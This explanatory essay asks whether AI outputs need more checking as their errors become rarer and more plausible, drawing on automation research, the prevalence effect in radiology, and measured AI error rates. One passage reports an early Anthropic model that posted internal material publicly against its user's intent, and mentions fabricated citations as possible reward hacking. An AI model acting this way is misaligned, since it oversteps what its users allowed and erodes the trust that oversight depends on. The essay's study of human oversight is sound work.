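# Should AI outputs be checked more as their errors become rarer and more persuasive?

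## What is the case for more checking as AI improves?

People use AI systems, mainly large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft reports, summarise documents, write code and answer questions. Some of the output is wrong, so somebody has to decide how much of it to check. As the systems improve, they make fewer errors. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried for more than forty years that greater reliability can increase the need for checking, because people stop looking for rare failures and so miss the ones that occur.

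Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for a market report. The report contains 400 figures, all correct except one, which gives a company's revenue for the wrong year. The number is plausible and the sentence around it reads well. The analyst looks up a few other figures, finds them correct, and sends the report to a client, who uses it to set a price.

The *error rate*, p, is the share of a system's outputs on a specified kind of task that are wrong. If each figure counts as one output, p is 1 in 400 here, or 0.25%. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts as right, and the *detection rate* is 1 − m. If analysts checked 1,000 such reports, each with one wrong figure, and caught 300 of the errors, their miss rate would be 70%. The other 700 would be *undetected errors*, which are wrong outputs that pass whatever checking they get and that people then use. A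 *false alarm* occurs when a checker rejects or "corrects" a figure that was right.

The analyst could have reread the table or asked the same system whether it was sure. *Independent checking* is stricter because it tests an output using evidence or a reviewer that does not share the source of the original error. Comparing the table with the company's published accounts would count. The *verification burden* is the time, attention and money that people spend finding out whether outputs are right. At two minutes a figure, tracing all 400 figures to their sources would take more than 13 hours and lead to one correction.

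Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that in May 2026 The New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

### The argument in steps

The case for more checking runs as follows.

1. Errors become rarer as AI systems improve.
2. The errors that remain look more like correct answers.
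3. People check less, because their checks keep finding nothing.
4. People use the outputs more widely and for higher stakes.
5. Undetected errors therefore do more harm, and independent checking grows in importance.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions can keep up with AI-written material, models the number of undetected errors in a period as the volume of outputs (V) times the error rate (p) times the share of errors that reviewers miss (m), written here as V × p × m. Multiplying this by the average harm per error gives total harm. Better systems lower p, but plausible errors and lazy checking raise m, and wider use raises both V and the average harm per error. Total harm can therefore rise or fall, depending on how fast each factor changes.

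Naito points out that an institution learns only about the errors its reviewers catch, so a falling count of reported errors could mean that the system has improved or that the reviewers have got worse.

### Three meanings of "importance"

"Importance" in the conclusion can refer to several quantities, which don't necessarily rise and fall together. Suppose a firm uses 10,000 AI outputs a year, 5% of which contain an error, and its staff catch four in five of those errors with a quick read. Some years later, the firm uses 50,000 outputs a year and the error rate is 0.5%, but the errors are so plausible that staff catch only one in five with a quick read. Each missed error costs $1,000. Staff would find any error in an output if they compared it with its original sources.

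| | Earlier system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 500 | 250 |
| Errors that the quick read misses | 100 | 200 |
| Total harm from undetected errors | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Value of comparing one more output with its sources | $10 | $4 |
| Share of errors that only the comparison can catch | 20% | 80% |

Total harm has doubled, so in that sense checking matters more. But the value of each extra check has fallen from $10 to $4, because the checker now has to go through 250 outputs, up from 100, to find one error that the quick read missed. If a comparison costs $6, it used to be worth comparing every output, but now the firm should compare none unless it can tell which are suspect, even though it loses twice as much to errors as before. Only higher stakes would reverse this. At $2,500 per error, a comparison would again be worth $10.

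The share of the remaining risk that only checking can remove has risen steeply. This affects how the firm should look for errors, since it can no longer rely on staff to notice what looks odd. But the share doesn't measure the size of the risk, and 80% of a negligible risk is still negligible. Showing that checking has become more important in one of these senses doesn't show that it has in the others.

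### From control rooms to language models

The argument is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed process plants and flight decks, where a computer ran normal operations and a person monitored it. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to do whatever they could not automate, including noticing when the computer fails.

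Even diligent operators do this job badly. They do not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and making them keep a log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They also cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time if it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. They can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable, which is a weak test if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge also described an early form of the plausible error, in which automatic control compensates for a developing fault, so that the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment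 in operator training.

For rare events, Bainbridge recommended alarms and simulator practice rather than simply more watching. She also cited a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. One important difference from office work is that her operators might have had seconds or minutes to act, whereas someone reading an AI-written report can put it down and open the sources. Her claim about attention carries over best, and later experimenters have tested it directly.

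Writers on language models give further reasons why the remaining errors are hard to spot. Schneier and Sanders (2025) write in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human mistakes come with warning signs, because they cluster at the edge of what a person knows and the person will often admit to not knowing. A language model states false things as confidently as true ones. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who also runs the technical side of an AI company, attributed this in comments to Axios to developers optimising their systems for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth. If he is right, training favours errors that people find acceptable.

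In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Karen Feigh (2026), a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, traces the burden that checking places on workers to what the engineer David Woods called a double bind in 1985. The machine has practical authority over the work, but the person remains responsible for it. Writers generally know when a draft is finished, but checkers have no natural point at which to stop, because they cannot tell in advance whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find one, they must correct it and check again; if they don't, they have nothing to show for the effort, and over time they grow less vigilant. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that they had been faster. That trial dates from 2025, and the tools have changed a good deal since. Feigh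 grants that such studies do not establish a universal "tax" on AI work.

Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, and missed small but consequential errors. A redesigned interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

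People without expertise in a subject are also less able to spot errors. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes an office worker who pastes a contract clause into a chatbot, asks whether it is enforceable and acts on the confident reply. A physician can usually recognise an implausible diagnosis, but this worker doesn't know enough to judge the answer. Stein claims that greater reliability makes the problem worse, based mostly on older research into automation in cockpits and clinics. Experiments are needed to show whether the claim also holds for people reading fluent prose.

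Anthropic made this argument about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, in the system card it published in April 2026, the technical report that accompanies a new model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the company called the model both its best-aligned to date, meaning that its behaviour best matched its developers' intentions, and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous routes. A more capable model can do more damage when it fails, it often uses methods that ordinary users find less intuitive, and its usefulness tempts people to oversee it less closely. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had given this model more freedom than earlier ones and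 had interacted with it less often.

The incidents behind this warning were harmful actions rather than wrong answers. One early version, for example, posted internal technical material publicly against its user's intent. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all from versions that preceded its most effective training changes. Better training greatly reduced the problem, which supports improving the model over monitoring it. But Anthropic did not know how large the risk was when it first deployed those versions and found out by observing them in use, which supports monitoring.

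### The case for less supervision

A natural objection to more checking is that a more accurate system needs less supervision, just as people don't recheck a pocket calculator. At an error rate of 0.25%, a checker examines 400 figures, on average, to find one mistake. If the checker also wrongly rejects 1% of the correct figures, those 400 checks produce about four false alarms and at most one real catch. Stein warns against complacency but concedes that skipping checks is often efficient, since verifying an output can take longer than generating it.

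*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) asks why an organisation would pay for verification instead of tolerating the errors if AI reaches 98% or 99% accuracy. It answers that professionals remain liable for errors in their field and that regulators demand verification in proportion to the consequences, whatever the average accuracy. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) responds similarly to the idea that AI will verify itself, arguing that high-stakes work needs a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for it. These are good reasons to expect professionals to keep checking, but they do not show that checking prevents more harm as errors become rarer.

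Naito answers the objection more directly. Reviewers sort an output by kind (a fact calls for a different test from an opinion), judge it, and then respond to it. Greater accuracy can reduce only the effort of judging, and Naito thinks that effort falls largely because reviewers skip this step. Meanwhile, the amount of material to review is growing. Researchers who adopted language models posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints (papers released before peer review), and the Japan Patent Office received about 2.7 times as many applications in December 2025 as in November.

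Those figures show that volume can rise quickly, but they support the argument less than it may seem. If output rose by 89% while the error rate halved and the miss rate stayed the same, slightly fewer errors would get through than before. Volume growth on that scale would then justify more checking only if the miss rate or the stakes also rose. Naito also confines the analysis to fields such as patents, litigation and peer review, where anyone can submit material, and leaves out cases such as a hospital whose fixed staff controls its own caseload.

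Considering the cost of checking resolves part of the disagreement. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on regulated firms, argues that this cost may limit the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Even if staff review every output, a tool pays for itself when checking is much cheaper than producing the output, as when software extracts fields from a form, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. The paper adds that nearly every pilot project reports accuracy, but almost none reports how easily people can detect the errors.

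### How rare are errors in late 2026?

All of this assumes that errors are becoming rare, which is true on some tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent tries will get all four right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who runs an automated process thousands of times. Better models were much more consistent, with scores ranging from 18.6% to 92.4% among 12 representative models.

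These percentages are not error rates for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, which probably makes it harder than a random set of equally simple questions. They also found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. This seems to conflict with Schneier and Sanders's description of AI errors as scattered at random, and it means checkers can focus on the kinds of tasks where errors are concentrated.

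Results for voting information are much less flattering. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections of November 2026, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The rate varied widely by product, at one answer in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot, and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across all the election questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

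McQue (2026) covered the story for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface; the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Other tests also found frequent problems. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reported in September on a study that judged nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. That standard is broader, so the two figures are hard to compare. For The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, examined more than 3,000 AI-written guides, whose errors included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Chatbots often went wrong by citing websites whose incorrect information also appeared to come from AI. A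 voter who followed such a citation would not have been checking the answer against an independent source.

None of these election tests repeats an earlier one, so they cannot show whether errors are becoming rarer. They do show that errors were still common on questions about dates and rules that differ from state to state, in the same autumn that the best models missed only a few per cent of Kelly and colleagues' questions. A system's error rate depends on the task, but Feigh notes that people tend to class an AI agent as either capable or incapable, with nothing in between. Someone who has seen a chatbot get hard questions right may therefore stop checking its answers about registration deadlines, which it still often gets wrong.

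## Can undetected errors increase while errors become rarer?

They can, within limits set by simple arithmetic. Undetected errors per output are p × m, the error rate times the miss rate. With V outputs in a period and an average loss of L from each undetected error:

total harm = V × p × m × L

### The limit on undetected errors per output

When the error rate falls, undetected errors per output rise only if the share of errors that checkers miss grows by a larger factor. Suppose a system's error rate falls fivefold, from 10% to 2%, while the share of errors that checkers miss rises sixfold, from 10% to 60%. Undetected errors then rise from 1% of outputs to 1.2%.

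The same improvement cannot increase undetected errors if checkers were already missing 30% of errors. Undetected errors would then have started at 3% of outputs. The new system is wrong only 2% of the time, so fewer errors would get through than before even if people stopped checking altogether. More generally, because the miss rate m cannot exceed 1, undetected errors per output must fall whenever the percentage drop in the error rate p is larger than the percentage of errors checkers used to catch. An 80% drop in errors could be offset if checkers had been catching 90% of them, but not if they had been catching 70%.

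The worry therefore applies mainly where checking used to be good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent each met one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. If real users are as inattentive, a 14% cut in the rate of dangerous commands would mean fewer get through, even if users stopped rejecting any. The testers were not working on their own code, though, and may have cared less about it than its owners would.

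### What a well-informed checker would do

The limit shows what is possible, which may be far from what is likely. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long people would check a draft if they knew the error rate and wanted to minimise total time, including time later spent cleaning up missed errors. The longer they search without finding anything, the less likely it is that an error remains. They stop when that probability is so low that another minute of checking would save less than a minute of cleanup on average. How low it has to be depends on how long errors take to find and clean up, but not on the initial error rate.

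In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the checker misses it. Checking stops paying when the chance of a remaining error reaches 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| Error rate | Time spent checking | Miss rate | Undetected errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
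| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

As the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the share of errors that the checker misses rises fivefold, even though nobody has been careless. The better system therefore saves time but does not change the number of undetected errors. Once the error rate is below 0.85%, the checker stops checking, and each further error the system avoids means one fewer undetected error.

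Undetected errors rise in this model if people trust the system too much. Someone who believes that the error rate is 1% when it is really 2% stops checking too early and misses errors in 1.7% of outputs, twice as many as a well-informed checker. Undetected errors also rise if errors get harder to find. If the average search takes ten minutes instead of five, even a well-informed checker will miss errors in 1.7% of outputs, because looking longer would not be worth the time.

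Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When told that errors occurred at a tenth of their true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when given the true rate. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs, so it is not evidence about people. The flat rate of undetected errors also depends on the model's assumptions. For example, if checkers stop at the first error they find, undetected errors rise from 0.60% of drafts when the error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%.

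### Shares, rates and totals

Invented citations are a rare case where researchers have measured several of these quantities outside the laboratory. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references were untraceable even before ChatGPT, so they counted only the excess over that earlier level as AI inventions. They estimate that moderators at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, miss 78.8% of invented references (the miss rate). By August 2025, 0.39% of all references in arXiv papers were invented (a rate per output). Across four collections of papers, they estimate a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

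The miss rate alone does not determine the other two measures, though they are easy to confuse. That 78.8% of fake references get through does not show that the literature is full of them or that the problem is growing. More than 99% of the references on arXiv are not AI inventions, and the miss rate would stay the same if the number of fakes halved. In the extreme case, the bottom row of the table above, every error goes undetected, yet users receive fewer undetected errors than in either of the other rows.

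The total does not measure harm either, because Zhao and colleagues count the invented references without estimating the losses they cause. An invented title in a list of sixty may mislead nobody, while one cited to support a drug dose could be dangerous.

### More outputs

The number of invented references kept rising in 2025 even though, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), newer models fabricate fewer of them. How many fewer depends on the model. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrication rates between 10.2% and 98.4% for models without web search. The trend is similar in biomedicine. An audit covered in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (CIDRAP, University of Minnesota) found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277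 in early 2026.

Worse moderation cannot explain much of this rise, because a miss rate of 78.8% can grow by a factor of at most 1.27. The main cause must be that authors either take more references from AI or check them less before submitting. Zhao and colleagues cannot fully separate the two, but two of their findings suggest that authors are taking more references from AI. Invented references were more common in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing, and the authors who cited them had roughly doubled their output on arXiv relative to comparable authors.

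Naito gives an example of the same effect. A review agency receives three times as many applications because developers use AI, and better screening halves its error rate. It then makes 3 × ½ = 1.5 times as many harmful approvals. Suppose the agency used to receive 1,000 applications a year, 2% of them harmful, and its reviewers missed one harmful application in five, so it approved four harmful applications a year. If it now receives 3,000 applications, 1% of them harmful, and its reviewers still miss one in five, it approves six.

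That calculation holds the miss rate constant, which requires three times as much reviewing. If the staff can still review only 1,000 applications and approve the other 2,000 unreviewed, the agency approves 22 harmful ones. Higher volume can therefore raise m as well as V. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI for safety research, argues that AI agents will produce more research, with more errors in total, and that hurried reviewers will catch fewer of them. Some evidence for this predates generative AI. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

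Estimates of total errors depend on accurate figures for volume. In a test for The New York Times, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026 (*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reprinted in The Star, 2026). The article calculated that, with more than 5 trillion searches a year, this still meant tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) put the total at up to 225 billion a year, half of 9% of 5 trillion. Neither estimate accounts for users who notice the error or for questions where it does not matter. Google objected that the test questions contained mistakes and did not resemble real searches. If the test is accurate, the error rate fell from 15% to 9%, so the number of wrong summaries rose only if the total number of summaries grew by more than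 two-thirds.

AI errors can also rise while total errors fall. Suppose a firm's staff write 10,000 reports and make a mistake in 3% of them, and the firm then gives the work to an AI system that makes a mistake in 1%. AI errors rise from zero to 100, but the total falls from 300 to 100. The formula includes only the harm from the outputs it covers, so that harm has to be compared with the harm from whatever those outputs replaced, and with the benefits of any extra work. Naito replies that in fields where errors are severe, people judge safety by the absolute number of serious failures. That is a reason to limit volume in those fields, but it doesn't show that slower or more error-prone human work would be better.

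### Does reliability raise volume and stakes?

Reliability could raise V and L by making people trust a system with more work, and with more important work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied more on AI that they thought was accurate, and in which a few visible errors sharply reduced their trust. Undetected errors don't reduce trust, so users may keep trusting a system with hidden errors, and give it more work, when the same number of obvious errors would have made them lose trust in it.

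The evidence on volume is suggestive. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded 392 decisions about whether to reject an AI system's help, verify its work or delegate fully. Participants delegated fully in 45 of the 217 cases where they reported high trust (21%), and in 3 of the 175 where they reported low trust (2%). Delegation was more common when trust was high, but people still kept control in 79% of the high-trust cases.

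Data from real use are also mixed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it. Some of the difference in approval may also exist because people who distrusted the agent left before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic later reported that business customers who adopted Claude Code's automatic approval mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The mode may not have caused that increase, since the busiest teams may have been the first to adopt it. If it did, errors per change would have to fall by about 20% to keep the total number of errors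 constant.

There is less evidence that people give AI higher-stakes tasks as they come to trust it more. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes that a worker may consider an agent highly accurate and still not give it important tasks. Anthropic examined a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and classed most as low-risk and only 0.8% as irreversible. It expects riskier uses to become more common as agents spread beyond software engineering, but data from a single period cannot show whether that is happening.

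People can offset higher stakes by checking more. In Lijo's example, if the loss from a missed error doubles to 1,200 minutes, a well-informed checker reduces undetected errors from 0.85% to 0.42% of drafts, and the expected loss per draft stays at about five minutes. Harm grows when people move a system to more important work but check it no more than before.

### When a few errors are catastrophic

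Past losses are a poor guide to risk if a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose a firm uses 10,000 AI outputs a year and 1% contain an undetected error that costs $100, for a total loss of $10,000 a year. A better system cuts undetected errors to 0.1%, but one in a thousand of those costs $1 million instead of $100. In about 99 years out of 100, the firm loses only around $1,000, so it could reasonably think that its risk has fallen by 90%. But its expected loss has risen to about $11,000 a year, of which about $10,000 comes from the rare $1 million errors.

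Averages also mislead when costly errors are harder to spot. Suppose 90% of errors cost $10 each and checkers miss 10% of them, while the other 10% cost $10,000 each and checkers miss 80% of them. The average miss rate is 17% and the average cost is $1,009. Multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of about $172 per error, but the true figure is about $801. The formula gives the right answer only if L is the average cost of the errors that checkers miss, or if the loss from each kind of error is calculated separately and then added up.

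Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, face this problem when scoring AI agents. To calculate an agent's safety score, they multiply the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtract the result from 1. They leave this score out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. But the safety score is also an average, so that agent would score 0.99, the same as an agent that commits only minor violations in 4% of its tasks, since a minor violation counts a quarter as much as a catastrophic one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so better performance elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it.

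Older industries set separate limits for the worst outcomes. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Such a limit makes sense when a single failure could bankrupt a firm or kill people, because avoiding many smaller errors would not make up for one such failure.

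## Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

People miss a larger share of targets when few of the items they look at contain one, at least when they search images. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. For someone checking AI output, the targets are errors, so the effect raises the share they miss as the error rate falls. Whether more errors get through in total depends on how steeply that share rises.

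Current research on this question began in 2005, when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people with no special training to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives the lower prevalence as 2%. Older studies of vigilance had already found that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. The 2005 pictures stayed on the screen until the observer moved on, so people could search for as long as they liked.

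Wolfe reports similar effects in cytologists reading cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are also more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

### Why rare targets escape

The simplest explanation is that people stop searching sooner after a long run of pictures without a target. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a T among similar shapes. They scored each student by the share of targets found minus the rate of false alarms. The average score was 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when a tenth did. Students who took longer to decide that a display had no T tended to score much higher when targets were rare (the correlation was 0.79).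 An earlier study that Peltier and Becker cite also found wide variation between people, with 3 of 40 finding none of the rare targets and 8 finding all of them.

People also become stricter about what they count as a target when targets are rare. Suppose a doubtful spot on an X-ray is four times as likely to appear if the patient has cancer as if she does not. A patient with the spot has an 80% chance of cancer if half of all patients have it, but only about a 4% chance if 1% do. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore report the spot when cancer is that common and ignore it when cancer is that rare. A stricter criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms, and the 2005 experiment found both. Wolfe notes that the shift reverses when targets become very common.

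People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises eye-tracking studies in which people often never looked directly at the rare targets they missed. When they did look at a target, they were more likely to dismiss it as a harmless object if it was rare. High stakes help only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find the rare targets, but prevalence influenced performance more than reward did when the two conflicted.

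Dewis and colleagues suspected that people miss rare targets because they get bored. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays each, and a quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses prevalence explained little once the model included mind wandering. The researchers still conclude that prevalence has some effect of its own. They measured mind wandering but did not induce it, so they cannot show that it caused the misses. Mind wandering also looks different from giving up early, since people took longer to declare a display empty when their minds wandered, whereas rarer targets made them quicker.

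The mix of causes probably depends on the task. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation. There is also evidence against the idea that people see the target but press the wrong button out of habit. Peltier and Becker report that the effect persisted in later experiments that let people correct their answers.

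Knowing the error rate does not stop people from missing rare errors either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The experimenters announced the share of cancerous cells before each block. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote among seven students did slightly worse, because voting helps only when the typical voter is right more than half the time.

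### Cancers in a hospital's ordinary work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists doing their jobs, who have more reason to care than students clicking through images for course credit. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal screening work of 14 breast radiologists at a large hospital. About 0.3% of the screening cases there showed cancer, close to the error rate in the market report with one wrong figure in 400. The added cases raised this only to about 1%. Each test case had a fictitious name and went to one radiologist, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one as a test. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, this time knowing they were in a study.

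In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. In the later session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the same cancers. Most of the cancers missed in the clinic were detectable, since all six readers found seven of the 15 in the later session and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate among healthy cases was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the later session. That fits a stricter criterion in the clinic, though a difference of this size could be chance.

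The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, calling a patient back had no consequences, so the radiologists may have felt freer to report doubtful spots. Evans and colleagues reply that real patients should, if anything, have made radiologists more careful in the clinic. A cleaner experiment was impractical because radiologists would have noticed if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% would have required thousands of healthy cases. The clinic miss rate is also based on 50 cancers, each read once by one radiologist, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Because the researchers chose cancers of varying difficulty, including some that an earlier reader had missed, neither setting's miss rate is a general estimate of how often radiologists overlook cancer.

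Even so, the study allows a simple calculation:

| | Half of cases have cancer | 1% of cases have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 12% | 30% |
| Cancers per 1,000 cases | 500 | 10 |
| Missed cancers per 1,000 cases | 60 | 3 |

Missed cancers fell from 6% of cases to 0.3%. The miss rate rose by a factor of 2.5, but prevalence fell by a factor of 50, so the effect is real but far too small to cancel the fall in prevalence. As explained earlier, the miss rate can only rise so far, and here even missing every cancer would not have cancelled that fall.

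AI systems usually improve in smaller steps. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, undetected errors increase only if the miss rate more than doubles. If the miss rate rises by the same proportion each time prevalence halves, the rise that Evans and colleagues found comes to about 18% per halving, and the rise in the 2005 experiment to about 29%. At those rates, each halving of the error rate still cuts undetected errors by 35% to 41%. Two measurements are not enough to show that the rise is even, and neither experiment went below 1%. But undetected errors would increase over a single halving only if most of the rise that Evans and colleagues measured across the whole range happened within that halving.

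The effect matters more to anyone judging whether checkers catch enough errors. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might account for half of the cancers that screening misses. The same people can find these cancers under other conditions, which is why planted errors and second readers have attracted so much interest.

### When the machine is usually right

The prevalence effect can occur without a machine. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right, so it depends on what people believe about the machine as well as on how often they find a target. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on it in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed it to how people allocate attention, and found that people skip independent verification most when they have a lot else to do.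 On that account, complacency is partly sensible, since attention given to a reliable machine is taken from other tasks.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a related pattern called the lumberjack analogy. As automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves, but people become much worse at monitoring the system and responding when it fails. But a system can take over more work without becoming more accurate, and the argument for more checking needs evidence about how well people monitor a system as its accuracy improves.

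Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, supplies some, along with a model of why accuracy might reduce effort. In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. An AI gives a signal, and the recruiter either acts on it or pays a cost, C, to study the candidate and get the answer right for certain. Studying is worthwhile only when the signal leaves enough doubt, which means that the probability of a good candidate lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so recruiters study fewer candidates. If half the candidates are good, and studying one costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth, the model's formulas give these results:

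| AI's accuracy on its own | Decisions made without study | Wrong decisions | Value per decision, less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 65% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.81 |
| 80% | 54% | 4.4% | 0.86 |
| 97% | 94% | 1.2% | 0.98 |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 65% to 80% triples the number of wrong decisions. Further improvement reduces them, because the AI makes so few errors that the lack of checking hardly matters. The turning point comes at a higher accuracy when study takes little effort relative to the stakes. If that effort is valued at 1% of a correct decision, wrong decisions peak when the AI is about 93% accurate, although even then they are only 0.1% of all decisions. The model supports the worry about a mediocre AI but contradicts it for an excellent one. The recruiter also gains from each improvement, since the effort saved is worth more than the extra mistakes. An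 employer or a candidate who bears the consequences of those mistakes may not consider this a gain.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the correct answers were known. One group had no AI. Each of the others received recommendations from an AI and was told whether it was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or practically perfect. The recruiters practiced on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback, for a bonus of up to $20 that depended on accuracy.

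Recruiters followed the AI that was 85% accurate about 74% of the time and the one that was 75% accurate about 53% of the time. They spent around 19 seconds on each application with the better AI and 30 seconds with the weaker one. Recruiters with no AI spent 20 seconds, so the gap is better explained by the weaker AI making people more careful than by the better AI making them less careful. The two AI groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to reveal more of an application, so the extra time may have gone into weighing the advice.

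The results for accuracy are weaker than the paper's title implies. Recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, about 74.4% with the better AI and 75.4% with the weaker one. The one-point gap between the AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored higher by a borderline statistically significant margin (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the weaker AI.

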